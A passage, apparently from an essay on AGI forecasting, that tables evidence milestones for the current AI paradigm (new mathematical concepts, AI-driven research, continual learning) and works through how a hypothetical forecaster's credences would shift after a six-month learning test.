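| New mathematical concepts | Many proofs, too recent to show lasting influence | Mathematicians adopt concepts that models introduced | Hundreds of correct and varied proofs yield none |
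| Ideas in AI research | Faster research, with people still choosing its direction | AI systems deserve first authorship for new training methods | Engineering is automated but the speed-up stops growing |
| Continual learning | Prototypes with changing weights | A pretrained model builds new skills on one another for months | Only a system with a different central learning method can do so |

Every result in the last column would count against the current paradigm, but only a working system with a different learning method would also raise the chance of AGI from a new one.

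Suppose our forecaster decides in advance that a language model has a 60% chance of passing the six-month test if S is true and a 20% chance if it isn't. A pass would raise her credence in S from 50% to 75%, and her chance of AGI by 2035 from 47.5% to 59%. A failure would lower the two figures to 33% and 40%. If a new kind of system then passed the same test, she might double her chance of AGI by 2035 if S is false, from 25% to 50%. Her overall chance would then rise from 40% to 57%, with her credence in S still at 33%.
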